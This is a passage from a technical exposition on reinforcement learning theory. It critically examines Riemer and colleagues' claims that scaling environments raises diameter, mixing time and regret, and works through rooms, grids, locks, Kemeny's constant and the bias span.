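A ring of rooms has a much larger diameter than an open grid with the same number of states. Suppose there are N rooms, each a grid of side d. The agent enters each room at one corner and leaves from the opposite corner, through a one-way door to the next room. Crossing a room and going through the door takes 2d − 1 steps. The longest trip goes from the entrance of one room to the exit corner of the room before it. This trip passes through every room, so D = N(2d − 1) − 1. Four rooms of side 5 have 100 states and a diameter of 35, compared with 18 for the open grid. Sixteen such rooms have 400 states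 and a diameter of 143, compared with 38.

The diameter is proportional to S if the number of rooms grows and their size stays the same, as Riemer and colleagues state, but to √S if a fixed number of rooms get larger. Two-way doors would roughly halve the longest trip without changing either rate.

The diameter also grows linearly when each door leads to a room drawn at random from all N. A particular room comes up once in N draws on average, so the agent has to pass through about N rooms to reach it. The diameter is this large because the agent can't control where it goes. If each room had ten doors, connected like the keys on the lock, an agent that could choose among them would reach any of 1,000 rooms by going through at most three doors, compared with about 1,000 when the doors are random.

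The largest claim concerns what Riemer and colleagues call "curricular" transitions, where the agent visits room 1, then rooms 1 and 2, then rooms 1, 2 and 3, and so on. They give a lower bound of order d·N! on the travel time and conclude that it grows at least as fast as S^(N−1).

With the order they list, the agent has made 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 visits by the time it first reaches room N, not a factorial number. For 16 rooms that is 136 visits, while 16! is about 21 trillion. The mistake is hard to notice in small cases because both formulas give 6 for three rooms, and their experiments with this order used only two, three and four rooms. With rooms of a fixed size, the travel time grows like N², which is quadratic in S if S counts only the N rooms.

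Even quadratic growth results only from how one counts the states. The exit from room 1 sometimes leads back to room 1 and sometimes to room 2, depending on how far the curriculum has progressed. Transitions in an MDP depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the position in the sequence. If the sequence starts again after room N, the environment is a ring of N(N + 1)/2 rooms, and its diameter is proportional to S, as in any other ring.

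In Riemer and colleagues' last example, the rooms form a ring and the agent can't affect when it moves on. It changes rooms every τ = c·d^x steps, where the designer picks c and x. They give a growth rate of S^(x/2) as x increases while the rooms stay the same, but increasing x adds no states. With 16 rooms of side d = 5 and c = 2, there are always 400 states, but τ rises from 50 to 1,250 as x goes from 2 to 4. Getting to the room just behind takes 15 changes, so the diameter rises from at least 750 to at least 18,750. These figures assume that the room changes by chance, with probability 1/τ per step. A change after exactly τ steps would require a clock in the state, so S would also grow with τ. The rate S^(x/2) makes sense only if x is fixed and the rooms grow, in which case the designer sets the exponent by choosing x.

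### One size, any diameter

A single unreliable action can make the diameter arbitrarily large. Zamir and colleagues use this in a lower-bound proof, where a tree leads to many candidate actions and only one of them can lead to the rewarding state. That action works with probability 2/D̃, where D̃ is a number they can set freely, and the diameter is 2⌈log_A S⌉ + D̃/2. With S = 1,000 states and A = 10 actions, the tree accounts for 6 steps, so the diameter is 56 when D̃ is 100 and 500,006 when D̃ is a million.

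Extra states can also shorten trips. A corridor of 1,024 rooms has a diameter of 1,023. Adding 1,023 junctions that form a binary tree above the rooms lets the agent travel between any two rooms by going up at most ten levels and down at most ten. The number of states nearly doubles, but the diameter falls to 20 or less.

A growth rate for D is therefore a property of a family of environments and the rule for enlarging them. The table compares several families, each at the sizes it allows that are closest to 100 and 10,000 states.

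| Environment and what grows | Growth of D | D near 100 states | D near 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock with ten keys, more digits | log S | 2 | 4 |
| Panel, more switches | log S | 7 | 13 |
| Corridor with a switch in each room, more rooms | log S | 10 | 28 |
| Cubic grid, longer sides | S^(1/3) | 12 | 63 |
| Square grid, longer sides | √S | 18 | 198 |
| Ring of 5 by 5 rooms with one-way doors, more rooms | S | 35 | 3,599 |
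| Chain with p = 0.35 and q = 0.05, more places | S | 329 | 33,329 |
| Chain with p = q = 0.2, more places | S² | 24,750 | about 250 million |
| Chain with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, more places | 2^S | about 6 × 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹¹ |

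## Why would scaling up an environment lengthen its mixing time?

The diameter grows at very different rates depending on how a designer adds states. Riemer and colleagues wanted a result that covers every kind of enlargement of practical interest, so they studied the mixing time, which is how long a policy needs to forget where it started. Their central theorem is that the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states in every family of environments that meets one broad condition. The idea is sound for environments that grow in space, but the proof has gaps, and some families meet the condition without mixing more slowly as they grow.

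### Forgetting the starting point

If an agent follows one policy for long enough, the probability of finding it in a given state usually settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting state. These probabilities form the policy's *steady-state distribution*. The *mixing time* is the number of steps until the agent's state probabilities are close to this distribution, whichever state it started in. By convention, "close" means that the probability of being in any set of states differs from its steady-state value by at most 1/4.

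On the hillside, "always climb" takes the robot to the top ledge and keeps it there. If the robot starts at the bottom, the probability that it is still below the top is just above 1/4 after 26 steps and just below 1/4 after 27, so the mixing time is 27. "Always let go" puts the robot at the bottom after one step, so its mixing time is 1. Mixing time therefore depends on the policy as well as the environment, and Riemer and colleagues study the mixing time of the optimal policy.

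A long mixing time makes short trials misleading. A learner that tests "always climb" for ten steps from the bottom will see no reward about three times in four, even though the policy's average reward is the best possible.

### Regions and visits

Riemer and colleagues explain the slower mixing by dividing the environment into regions. A *region* R is a connected set of states, and μ(R) is the long-run share of time the policy spends there. The *boundary* ∂R is the set of states in R from which the policy can leave R in one step. The other states of R are its *interior*.

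A cleaning robot moves around a floor divided into a three-by-three grid of square zones, each d cells wide. At every step it picks one of four directions at random, and stays put if a wall is in the way. In the long run it spends equal time on every cell, so it spends a ninth of its time in the middle zone. The boundary of that zone is its outer ring of 4(d − 1) cells.

The *residence time* of a region is the average length of one visit:

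residence time of R = μ(R) / (probability, per step, of a move out of R)

With d = 10, the robot is in the middle zone on one step in 9 and walks out of it on one step in 90, so a visit lasts 10 steps on average. With d = 100, a visit lasts 100 steps on average. The *bottleneck ratio* of a region is one divided by its residence time, which is the chance that a robot somewhere in the region leaves on the next step.

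Long visits slow down mixing. Suppose the robot starts in the middle zone, at a random cell. If visits last 100 steps on average, the chance that it has left the zone within t steps is at most t/100. For small t it is therefore still very likely to be inside, whereas the steady-state probability is only 1/9. The policy hasn't mixed until the difference between these probabilities falls to 1/4, which gives

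mixing time ≥ (3/4 − μ(R)) × residence time of R

For the middle zone the factor is 0.64, so the mixing time is at least 64 steps when d = 100. The inequality holds for every region, but it is most useful for a region where visits are long and the policy spends no more than about half its time.

Narrow exits strengthen the effect. If walls enclose the middle zone except for a single doorway, the robot can leave from only one of the zone's d² cells, and only by picking the right direction. A visit lasts 4d² steps on average, or 40,000 steps for d = 100.

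### The theorem

Riemer and colleagues describe an environment by n numbers, such as its length, its width or its number of tasks. In a *scalable MDP*, some of these numbers increase in proportion to a size parameter ν, and the number of states grows without limit. At least one region R must also keep an interior as it grows, which they write as μ(∂R) < μ(R). They exclude families in which the boundaries of regions outgrow the interiors, because those regions eventually have no interior left. They regard such problems as bounded in complexity and irrelevant to designing algorithms that scale.

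The second definition, *polynomial mixing time*, has a misleading name. A family of environments meets it if the way the family mixes multiplies the lower bound on regret by at least S^k for some k > 0. The definition concerns regret rather than mixing time itself, and S^k is a minimum, so exponential growth also counts as polynomial. In the mathematics of random processes, by contrast, polynomial mixing is usually desirable, because it means the mixing time grows *at most* like a power of the size parameter.

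The name is also easily confused with polynomial decay. *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Riemer and colleagues for applications with "polynomial decay rates". A decay rate describes how fast the influence of the starting state fades over time in one fixed environment. In a finite environment that mixes at all, that influence eventually fades exponentially. Riemer and colleagues' theorem instead compares environments of different sizes.

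By Proposition 1, a family has a polynomial mixing time if any one of several quantities, including the mixing time and the travel time of the optimal policy, grows at least like a power of S. Proposition 2 uses the inequality above to add the residence time of a region to these quantities. These propositions lead to Theorem 1, which states that every scalable MDP has a polynomial mixing time.

The proof starts from the fact that an agent can leave a region only from its boundary. The probability of an exit on any given step is therefore at most μ(∂R), so

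residence time of R ≥ μ(R) / μ(∂R)

In the middle zone of the floor, 36 of 100 cells are on the boundary when d = 10, and 396 of 10,000 when d = 100. The inequality gives residence times of at least 2.8 and 25 steps. The true residence times are 10 and 100 steps, which are 3.6 and 3.96 times as long, because a robot on the boundary usually steps to another cell in the zone.

Riemer and colleagues then replace these shares of time with numbers of states, so the ratio grows like the size of the region divided by the size of its boundary. If the region grows like a ball of radius ν in n dimensions, its volume grows like ν^n and its surface like ν^(n−1), so the ratio grows like ν. The number of states S also grows like ν^n, so ν is of order S^(1/n). They conclude that the mixing time is at least of order S^(1/n).

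For the floor, n is 2 and the theorem gives a mixing time of order √S. Here n has to be the number of dimensions, although it is defined as the number of parameters. The floor's only parameter is its side d, and n = 1 would give a mixing time of order S.

### From time to states

The step from shares of time to numbers of states doesn't work as written, because it starts from the claim that μ(R)/μ(∂R) can't fall as the environment grows. The definition of a scalable MDP requires only that this ratio stay above 1, so it could fall from 10 to 2.

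The algebra fails even if the claim is true. Writing R₀ for the original region and R_ν for the enlarged one, Riemer and colleagues derive

μ(R_ν)/μ(∂R_ν) ≥ (μ(R₀) − μ(R_ν)) / (μ(∂R₀) − μ(∂R_ν))

This inequality is correct under the stated assumptions, but its right-hand side can never exceed the original ratio, μ(R₀)/μ(∂R₀). Suppose the agent initially spends 40% of its time in a region and 10% on its boundary, a ratio of 4. After enlargement, the shares are 30% and 1%, a ratio of 30, but the right-hand side is only 10/9, or about 1.1. Because this lower bound never exceeds 4, it doesn't prove that the ratio grows indefinitely.

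The growth enters only when they replace the two differences with straight-line approximations, in which each added state changes the region's share of time by the same amount. These approximations work for a small enlargement, but the theorem is about unlimited ones. If the agent spent 40% of its time in a region of 100 states, and that share fell by 0.1 percentage points with each added state, the share would be zero after 400 additions and negative after that.

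This step becomes valid if we assume that the policy visits boundary states at most C times as often as it visits the average state in the region. Then μ(R)/μ(∂R) is at least 1/C times the number of states in the region divided by the number on its boundary. The wandering cleaning robot satisfies this assumption with C = 1.

Optimal policies often leave a region much sooner than its number of states would suggest, because they head for a goal. Suppose an agent enters a square room of d² cells at one corner and leaves by a single exit at the opposite corner. When d = 100, the shortest route out takes 199 steps, whereas an estimate based on the number of cells would be 10,000. If the exit is right next to the entrance, the visit lasts 2 steps however large the room is. Mixing still slows down as the room grows, but the cause is the distance an agent starting in the far corner must walk to the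 exit, rather than residence time.

### Families that grow without slowing down

The comparison with a ball fails in one of Riemer and colleagues' examples, where the agent crosses a room and then enters a room drawn at random from all N. If the rooms are 5 by 5 and each move fails half the time, leaving the agent in place, then crossing a room and going through the door takes nine successful moves, or about 18 steps. If the region is half of the rooms, the agent spends a ninth of its time there at the exits, whatever N is. The region therefore always keeps an interior, and the family is a scalable MDP.

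After the agent goes through one door, it is equally likely to be in any room, regardless of where it started. A direct calculation shows that the mixing time is at most 24 steps, whether there are 100 rooms or a million. Adding rooms does not change the ratio of boundary to interior.

But with 1,000 rooms, reaching a particular one takes about 18,000 steps, roughly 750 times the mixing time. This contradicts a rule that Riemer and colleagues rely on, that twice the mixing time is at least the diameter. In the standard rule, "diameter" means the fewest moves that could take the agent between the two most distant states. They apply the rule to expected travel time, which can be far longer when the agent's movement depends on chance.

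Environments that grow by gaining independent variables also meet the definition. Suppose the panel of switches changes by itself. At each step, a coin toss sets one randomly chosen switch on or off, and the agent earns reward for responding correctly to what it sees. Let the region be all the combinations with at most half of the switches on, and its boundary those with exactly half on. With 20 switches, the panel is in the region 59% of the time and on the boundary 18% of the time. With 40 switches, these shares are 56% and 13%, so the interior does not vanish as switches are added.

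The mixing time grows far less than the number of states. Once every switch has been set at random at least once, the starting combination has no influence on the current one. With 20 switches, the probability that this has happened is at least 3/4 after 86 steps, so the mixing time is at most 86. With 40 switches, the same argument gives a mixing time of at most 201, while the number of states rises from about a million to about a trillion.

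If the number of switches is the only size parameter, the theorem implies that mixing time grows at least in proportion to S, which would mean a million-fold increase. The discrepancy arises because the proof assumes the number of states is a power of the size parameter, whereas the panel has 2^m states for m switches. Counting each switch as a separate parameter doesn't help, because S^(1/n) is then 2 at every size and the theorem no longer implies any growth. The definition covers such environments, but the proof excludes them without explanation.

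### From slow mixing to long trips

The lower bound on regret contains the diameter D, not the mixing time. To draw a conclusion about regret, Riemer and colleagues also need to show that a long mixing time implies a large diameter. They use an existing result that the mixing time is at most of order D³, so D is at least of order the cube root of the mixing time.

Taking the cube root of the mixing time weakens the conclusion considerably. On a grid floor where the mixing time grows like √S, the cube root gives a travel time of order S^(1/6), which multiplies the regret bound by S^(1/12). Multiplying the number of states by 100 then raises the bound by an extra factor of about 1.5. The grid's actual diameter, which grows like √S, would give an extra factor of about 3.2.

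The proof by Riemer and colleagues also applies the borrowed result too broadly, to any policy in any MDP. The result covers only an agent that moves at random over a network where every state has a limited number of neighbours and the network looks the same from every state. A floor with walls doesn't meet the last condition, because a corner differs from the middle.

Mixing time can grow much faster than the distance across an environment, as in a branching system of corridors. Suppose each junction leads to two more, for 20 levels, and an agent stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring junction. There are about a million junctions, and the two most distant are 38 moves apart. The mixing time is at least 524,000 steps, because an agent in one half of the system must return to the first junction to reach the other half. Adding ten levels multiplies this lower bound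 by about a thousand, but the cube of the longest distance by less than four.

Even in symmetric networks, the exact relation between diameter and mixing time is hard to determine. Riemer and colleagues mention a conjecture that D³ can be replaced by D². *Mixing time and expansion of non-negatively curved Markov chains* proves the exact order of the mixing time, but only for symmetric networks with few neighbours per state and non-negative curvature. Roughly, non-negative curvature means that two random walkers starting at neighbouring states can move so that the distance between them doesn't grow on average.

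A better tool was a standard inequality that applies to any policy that keeps returning to every state. It limits a time-averaged version of the mixing time to four times the policy's longest expected travel time between states, plus one step. This version, which Riemer and colleagues call the Cesàro mixing time in Proposition 1, is the number of steps until the agent's probabilities of being in each state, averaged over the run so far, are close to their steady-state values. The inequality needs no symmetry and involves no cube, so if this mixing time grows like S^k, the policy's longest travel time must grow at least as fast. However, this is the travel time of one fixed policy, not the diameter in the regret bound.

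### A simpler argument for space

When an environment consists of positions in space, a short argument shows the growth in mixing time that Riemer and colleagues sought to establish. If two robots start in opposite corners of a 100 by 100 grid, they are 198 moves apart. After both follow the same policy for 98 steps, neither has moved more than 98 cells, so they can't be in the same cell. Their probability distributions have no cells in common, so they can't both be close to the same steady-state distribution. The mixing time is therefore at least 99 for every policy that has a single steady-state distribution.

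In general, the mixing time is at least half the number of moves between the two most distant states. The counting argument for the diameter also gives a lower bound on this distance, provided that moves count in either direction. The mixing time therefore grows at least like S^(1/m) wherever the number of states within r moves grows at most like r^m. For a two-dimensional floor this is √S, the same rate as in Theorem 1, but without any assumption about how the policy divides its time. The argument doesn't cover the random rooms or the panel of switches, because the number of states within r moves grows too quickly there.

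Reasoning about regions is still useful when an environment has bottlenecks. For the walled zone with one doorway and d = 100, the two-robot argument gives a mixing time of a few hundred steps, while the residence time of 40,000 steps gives a mixing time of more than 25,000.

The same reasoning covers the main setting Riemer and colleagues consider, in which an agent must handle several tasks and the environment switches between them after a fixed time. A task's residence time is then its duration. The paper describes a common experimental design with six Atari games and 50 million steps per game. If the agent spends a sixth of its time on each game, the mixing time is at least 7/12 of 50 million, or about 29 million steps. This bound follows from the inequality for residence times alone, so the gaps in the proof of Theorem 1 do not affect it.

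*Balancing Context Length and Mixing Times for Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Riemer, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from the environment to the agent's memory. It studies environments where the agent sees only part of the state and so bases its actions on a window of past observations. The paper proves a link between the length of that window and the mixing time in large environments with hidden sub-tasks, and its experiments with Transformers support the link's relevance. A longer window lets the policy take account of older events, but it can also make the policy slower to evaluate and so slow down learning. One reason is that the contents of the window also have to settle into their long-run distribution. An agent that acts on its last 1,000 observations can still be reacting to its starting point 999 steps later, even in a small environment.

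## Is the optimal policy's own travel time the same as the diameter?

Mixing time gives, at best, the travel time of one fixed policy, while the regret bound contains the diameter D, which is defined by letting the agent choose a policy for each destination. The *traversal time* of a policy is the longest expected trip between two states when the agent follows that policy for every trip.

Riemer and colleagues call this the policy's diameter, and they write D* for the smallest traversal time that any single policy achieves. Their definition reverses the order of the two operations in the definition of D:

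D = max over pairs of states ( min over policies of the expected travel time )

D* = min over policies ( max over pairs of states of the expected travel time )

An agent that must use one policy for all trips can't travel faster than one that picks the best policy for each trip, so D is at most D*. The optimal policy is one of the policies available to the first agent, so D* is at most the optimal policy's traversal time.

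On the hillside, D is 20. A robot that climbs from the bottom and middle ledges and lets go at the top visits every ledge, and its longest trip takes 20 steps, so D* is also 20. The optimal policy never comes down, so its traversal time is infinite.

### One policy needs at least S − 1 steps

Any policy that reaches all S states spends at most 1/S of its time in at least one of them. A policy that spends a share μ of its time in a state returns there every 1/μ steps on average, so it takes at least S steps on average to return to its least visited state. After the first of these steps, there is at least one possible next state from which the rest of the trip takes at least S − 1 steps on average. Every policy's traversal time is therefore at least S − 1, and it is infinite if the policy never reaches some state. Breen's *Minimising the largest mean first passage time of a Markov chain* also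 derives a lower bound on the longest average trip from the long-run share of time spent in each state.

A 10 by 10 grid has a diameter D of 18. A robot that follows a loop through all 100 cells needs 99 steps to reach the cell just behind it, so D* is 99. The gap is wider on the ten-key lock that remembers three digits. Its diameter is 3, but D* is 999 because the agent types a sequence of digits that passes through each of the 1,000 three-digit combinations once before repeating.

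An optimal policy's longest travel time is usually much greater than D*, because maximizing reward rarely requires visiting every state. Suppose the goal is in one corner of the 10 by 10 grid, and the step after reaching it moves the agent to a random cell, as if a new episode had begun. Under the optimal policy, the agent always walks straight back to the goal. It reaches the opposite corner only when a restart puts it there, which has a 1 in 100 chance. A restart and the walk back together take ten steps on average. The longest trip is to that opposite corner from a cell next to it, and takes 999 steps on average.

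For a grid of side d with such restarts, the optimal policy's traversal time is d³ − 1, which grows like S^1.5. For an example of this kind, Riemer and colleagues say only that the traversal time grows at least as fast as √S, which is also the rate at which D grows.

| Environment | States | D | D* | Optimal policy's traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state block with a crossing time of 50 steps | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
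| Hillside | 3 | 20 | 20 | infinite |
| 10 by 10 grid with restarts | 100 | 18 | at least 99 | 999 |
| 100 by 100 grid with restarts | 10,000 | 198 | at least 9,999 | 999,999 |
| Three-digit lock that pays only at 000 | 1,000 | 3 | 999 | infinite |

### The average trip is long too

The longest trip might be a poor guide to the others, since it ends in a state the policy hardly ever visits. Kemeny and Snell showed in 1960 that if we instead choose the destination at random, in proportion to how often the policy visits each state, the expected length of the trip is the same from every starting state. Hunter (2012), in *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains*, remarks that nobody had explained, beyond the mathematics, why this is so.

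A short argument makes it plausible that the average trip is equally long from every state. Each step brings the agent one step closer, on average, to every destination except the state it is leaving. If the agent spends a share μ of its time in that state, this shortens the average trip by 1 − μ. The agent will also need 1/μ − 1 more steps, on average, to return to the state it left. Weighted by μ, this adds 1 − μ, so the two effects cancel, and the average trip from any state equals the mean of the average trips from its possible next states. A state with the longest average trip can therefore lead only to states with equally long ones, and because the policy reaches every state, the average trip is the same from all of them. Ortner's *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* gives another explanation, using a formula that links travel times to the advantage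 in total reward of starting in one state rather than another.

Kemeny's constant, K, also has a formula in terms of eigenvalues. An eigenvalue λ of a policy's transition matrix is the factor by which one step multiplies a particular pattern of deviation from the steady state. The steady state itself has the eigenvalue 1, and the remaining S − 1 eigenvalues give

K = Σ 1/(1 − λ)

These eigenvalues have absolute value at most 1, so |1 − λ|² = 1 − 2 Re λ + |λ|² is at most 2(1 − Re λ). The real part of 1/(1 − λ) is (1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|², so it is at least 1/2. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so the imaginary parts cancel when the S − 1 terms are added, and K is at least (S − 1)/2.

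*The Distribution of Mixing Times in Markov Chains* (2011) gives this minimum as (S + 1)/2 because it also counts the trip from a state back to itself, which adds 1. The loop through the 10 by 10 grid attains the minimum, with trips averaging 49.5 steps. A policy that jumps to a random cell at every step would average 99.

So an agent that follows a single policy in this grid needs at least 49.5 steps for an average trip, wherever it starts, while one that can choose a policy for each trip needs at most 18 steps for even the longest trip.

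A policy that mixes quickly can still take many steps to travel between states. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) derives an upper limit on Kemeny's constant, which measures a policy's average travel time. If a trip from a state to itself counts as zero steps, the limit is (S − 1)/(1 − λ*), where λ* is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1. When λ* = 0.5, the effect of the starting state fades within a few steps, apart from a factor that depends on S. With 100 states, the average trip still takes between 49.5 and 198 steps.

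### Travel time and mixing time come apart

As the random rooms showed, a policy's longest expected trip can far exceed twice its mixing time, contrary to the rule that Riemer and colleagues rely on. Since every policy's longest expected trip is at least S − 1 steps in an environment with S states, their rule would imply that no policy can mix in fewer than (S − 1)/2 steps. But a policy that jumps to a random one of 1,000 states at every step mixes in one step and takes 1,000 steps on average to reach any particular other state.

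Conversely, the optimal policy can mix slowly even when the diameter is small. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent earns 1 for each step it stays in its current room and 0 for each step it moves to the other. The optimal policy is always to stay. If the agent accidentally slips into the other room once in a million steps, this policy's mixing time is about 350,000 steps, although the diameter is 1.

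### Moving the bound to the optimal policy

Riemer and colleagues restate the √(DSAT) lower bound twice, once with D* in place of D and once with the optimal policy's traversal time. Both replacements are at least as large as D, and a lower bound does not imply a larger one, so neither new bound follows from the original.

They argue in an appendix that D* and the optimal policy's traversal time are equal in the environment that Jaksch and colleagues used, so the proof applies to both. They add that the bound must hold for the optimal policy, because otherwise it would invalidate an earlier lower bound by Kearns and Singh, who studied how long a learner needs to approach the best average reward.

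The first argument is correct for the simplified environment, where Jaksch and colleagues merge all the copies into one two-state block. With a crossing time of 50 steps, D, D* and the optimal policy's traversal time are all 50. But their theorem is about the full environment, the tree of copies. There, the optimal policy goes to the copy with the good action and never leaves it, so its traversal time is infinite, while the diameter is about 106 in the 100-state example.

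Riemer and colleagues assume that all policies keep returning to the same set of states, which rules out the tree of copies. They point out that adding a tiny probability to every transition makes any environment satisfy this assumption. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 10⁻⁸ chance of jumping to each of the 100 states. The diameter hardly changes. The optimal policy can now reach the rewarding state of another copy, but only by waiting about 100 million steps for such a jump.

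With a run of 10¹² steps, the good action's advantage in the proof is 0.0000004, and a learner that never finds it loses about 5 million. If we replace D with 100 million, the theorem's formula gives a loss of 4.7 billion. A learner that stays in one copy and uses its ordinary actions cannot lose nearly that much, so the proof does not carry over.

The equality in the two-state block can't justify the replacement anyway. In that block, 50 is also 25 times the number of states, but that doesn't show that regret in general grows with √(25S·SAT). A proof based on one example shows that regret is large in that example, but not which of several quantities with the same value there affects regret in other environments.

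A different environment does support a bound that involves the optimal policy's traversal time. It has one rewarding state and S − 1 empty ones. Each empty state has its own hidden good action, which raises the chance of reaching the rewarding state from δ to δ + ε. If the agent doesn't reach the rewarding state, it lands in a random empty state. From the rewarding state, it drops to a random empty state with probability δ.

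If 1/δ is at least S, the optimal policy's traversal time is of order 1/δ. Each empty state is a separate bandit problem, and together they force regret of order √(SAT/δ). But leaving the rewarding state takes 1/δ steps under any policy, so the diameter is also of order 1/δ. The example agrees with the original theorem but doesn't show what happens when the diameter is much smaller than the optimal policy's traversal time.

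### Kearns and Singh's mixing time

The second argument depends on a different mixing time, the *return mixing time*. This is the number of steps after which a policy's expected average reward so far stays within some margin ε of its long-run average, wherever it started. On the hillside, a robot that starts at the bottom and always climbs loses about 20 in total, so its average reward is within 0.1 of the best after 200 steps and within 0.01 after 2,000. These times are finite even though the policy's traversal time is infinite, so a lower bound in terms of return mixing time can hold whether or not the one for traversal time does.

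The figures on the hillside equal D/ε. Jaksch and colleagues remark that it is easy to construct environments where the return mixing time is about that long. For optimal play it can't be longer. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two starting states differ by at most D in total expected reward under optimal play, so after h steps the average reward is at most D/h away from its long-run value. This gives

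D ≥ ε × (return mixing time for margin ε)

A long return mixing time implies a large diameter, and Kearns and Singh's bound doesn't require a regret bound based on the optimal policy's traversal time.

### What known algorithms rule out

A lower bound of order √(D*·SAT) does not hold even for the best guarantee a learner can give, because in long runs Zhang and Ji's algorithm keeps regret to order √(DSAT), up to logarithmic factors, if it is given a suitable upper bound on the bias span.

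For the six-digit lock, D is 6 and D* is 999,999. A bound based on D* would be about 400 times as large as one based on D, and for a twelve-digit lock it would be about 290,000 times as large. Logarithmic factors grow only like powers of the number of digits, so they can't offset this growth as the lock gets longer. Adding tiny random jumps to satisfy the assumption about policies changes little, because D stays small and D* is still at least S − 1.

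The older guarantee for UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, is too loose to settle the question for D*. It is of order DS√(AT), which is never smaller than S√(AT), the minimum value of √(D*·SAT). The guarantee does rule out a bound based on the optimal policy's traversal time, because it remains finite on the hillside, where that traversal time is infinite.

Using D* also makes the claim about scale trivial. Riemer and colleagues allow for simple problems where D* is as small as log_A S − 3, but that lower bound comes from the theorem about D. D* is at least S − 1, which is much larger in a large environment. By their Proposition 1, a family has a polynomial mixing time if D* grows at least like a power of S, so every family of growing environments would qualify, including the lock, and the condition that regions keep an interior would be unnecessary.

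### The claim in terms of the diameter

A weaker claim does follow. If D grows at least like S^k in a family of environments, and the number of actions A and the run length T are fixed with T at least DSA, then the worst-case regret among environments of the same size and diameter grows at least like S^((1+k)/2). The environment with this regret might be outside the family.

For positions in space, the number of states within reach gives the exponent k directly. The exponent can also come from the return mixing time. If optimal play needs a time of order S^k to come within a fixed margin of its long-run average reward, D must grow at least as fast as S^k. This argument doesn't require symmetry, a cube root or the optimal policy's traversal time.

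Riemer and colleagues measured return mixing times for pretrained policies that played Atari games in a random order. With 1,000 steps per game and a margin of 10%, the average time grew roughly linearly as the number of games rose from two to four to six. With seven games, it also grew linearly as the time per game rose from 1,000 to 30,000 steps. These results suggest that D grows too, but the connection is weak. The policies were good, though not necessarily optimal, and the measurements used rewards from individual runs, which include chance fluctuations that the definition averages out.

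When the environment switches tasks by itself, the diameter has a firm lower bound. Suppose there are N tasks, each lasting τ steps, and the agent can't influence which one comes next. All policies then produce the same sequence of tasks, so the argument about the least visited state applies to tasks too, and this time it limits D itself. From some task, the agent must wait for at least N − 1 switches on average before it reaches the least visited one. Therefore

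D ≥ (N − 1)τ

however the tasks are connected. Riemer and colleagues state a bound of the same order for D*, and here it carries over to the diameter. With six Atari games and 50 million steps per game, D is at least 250 million. If each new task adds the same number of states, D grows at least in proportion to S, and √(DSAT) grows in proportion to S instead of √S.

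## Does a large diameter always mean large regret?

A large diameter doesn't always mean large regret. The √(DSAT) lower bound concerns the hardest environments with a given number of states S, number of actions A and diameter D, and other environments with the same S, A and D can be easy. In a corridor of 1,000 rooms where every action in every room gives a reward of 0.5, the diameter is 999, but regret is zero because every policy earns the same reward. Raising the limit on D in the class of MDPs that Shihab and colleagues use adds harder environments to the class without making the existing ones harder.

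A long trip matters for regret only if the agent loses reward by having to make it. The bias span measures that loss.

### The bias span

The *bias* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and plays optimally, minus the best average reward ρ* for every step it takes:

h(s) = expected sum of (reward − ρ*) over all steps, starting from s

Only differences in bias matter. The *bias span* is the largest bias in the environment minus the smallest. On the hillside, ρ* is 1 and a robot on the top ledge earns 1 at every step, so the top has a bias of 0. A robot on the middle ledge loses 10 steps of reward on its way up, and a robot at the bottom loses 20, so their biases are −10 and −20. The span is 20, the same as the diameter.

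The span can't be larger than the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Bartlett and Tewari prove this by comparing a good state g with a bad state b. An agent in b can always travel to g and play optimally from there. It earns at least 0 on each step of the trip, when the average would have been ρ*, so

h(g) − h(b) ≤ ρ* × (expected travel time from b to g)

The travel time is at most D and ρ* is at most 1, so the span is at most D. It can be much smaller if trips towards better states are short, since only those trips count, or if ρ* is tiny, since each step of a trip loses at most ρ*.

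In the 100-state environment from the lower-bound proof, being in the rewarding state rather than the empty one is worth about 25, and the walk through the tree can lose about 3 more, so the span is about 28, while the diameter is about 106. In long runs, Zhang and Ji's algorithm keeps regret to order √(span × SAT), up to logarithmic factors, so a smaller span gives a smaller bound on regret whatever the diameter.

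### One grid, two ways to pay

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time on a square grid of side d, and only one corner gives a reward. In the *parking* version, the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in that corner, and it can stay there by pushing against the wall. In the *delivery* version, the robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the corner, and its next step takes it to a random cell, where a new delivery begins.

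A parked robot earns 1 at every step, so ρ* is 1. A robot that starts k moves away loses k steps of reward. The opposite corner is 2(d − 1) moves away, so the span equals the diameter, which is 18 for d = 10.

The delivery robot starts each job an average of d − 1 moves from the corner and needs one more step to collect its reward and move on, so it earns an average of 1 every d steps, and ρ* is 1/d. Starting k moves further away delays every later delivery by k steps, which reduces total reward by k/d. The farthest start is 2(d − 1) moves from the corner, so the span is 2(d − 1)/d, which stays below 2 however large the grid is.

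| Side d | Diameter, both versions | Span, parking | ρ*, delivery | Span, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 198 | 198 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 0.001 | 1.998 |

For d = 100, the regret guarantee of order √(span × SAT) is a tenth as large for delivery as for parking. With A and T fixed, it grows like S^(3/4) for parking but only like √S for delivery. The growth of the diameter therefore doesn't determine how the guarantee grows, even for two environments with the same floor plan.

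Small regret doesn't mean the delivery robot learns quickly, though. Its regret is small partly because it has little reward to lose. On the 100 by 100 grid, even a perfect delivery robot earns only one hundredth as much as a parked one. As a share of the maximum possible reward, the regret guarantee for delivery is ten times worse than the one for parking.

### Trips the agent never needs to make

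The span can be finite even when the diameter is infinite. Suppose an agent starts in a waiting room where the reward is 0.95 per step. At each step, it has a 1/100 chance of moving to a second room, where the reward is 1 per step and from which it can never return. The diameter is infinite because the agent can't get back to the waiting room. The optimal average reward ρ* is 1, so the agent gets 0.05 less than ρ* on each step it waits. It waits 100 steps on average, so the span is 5.

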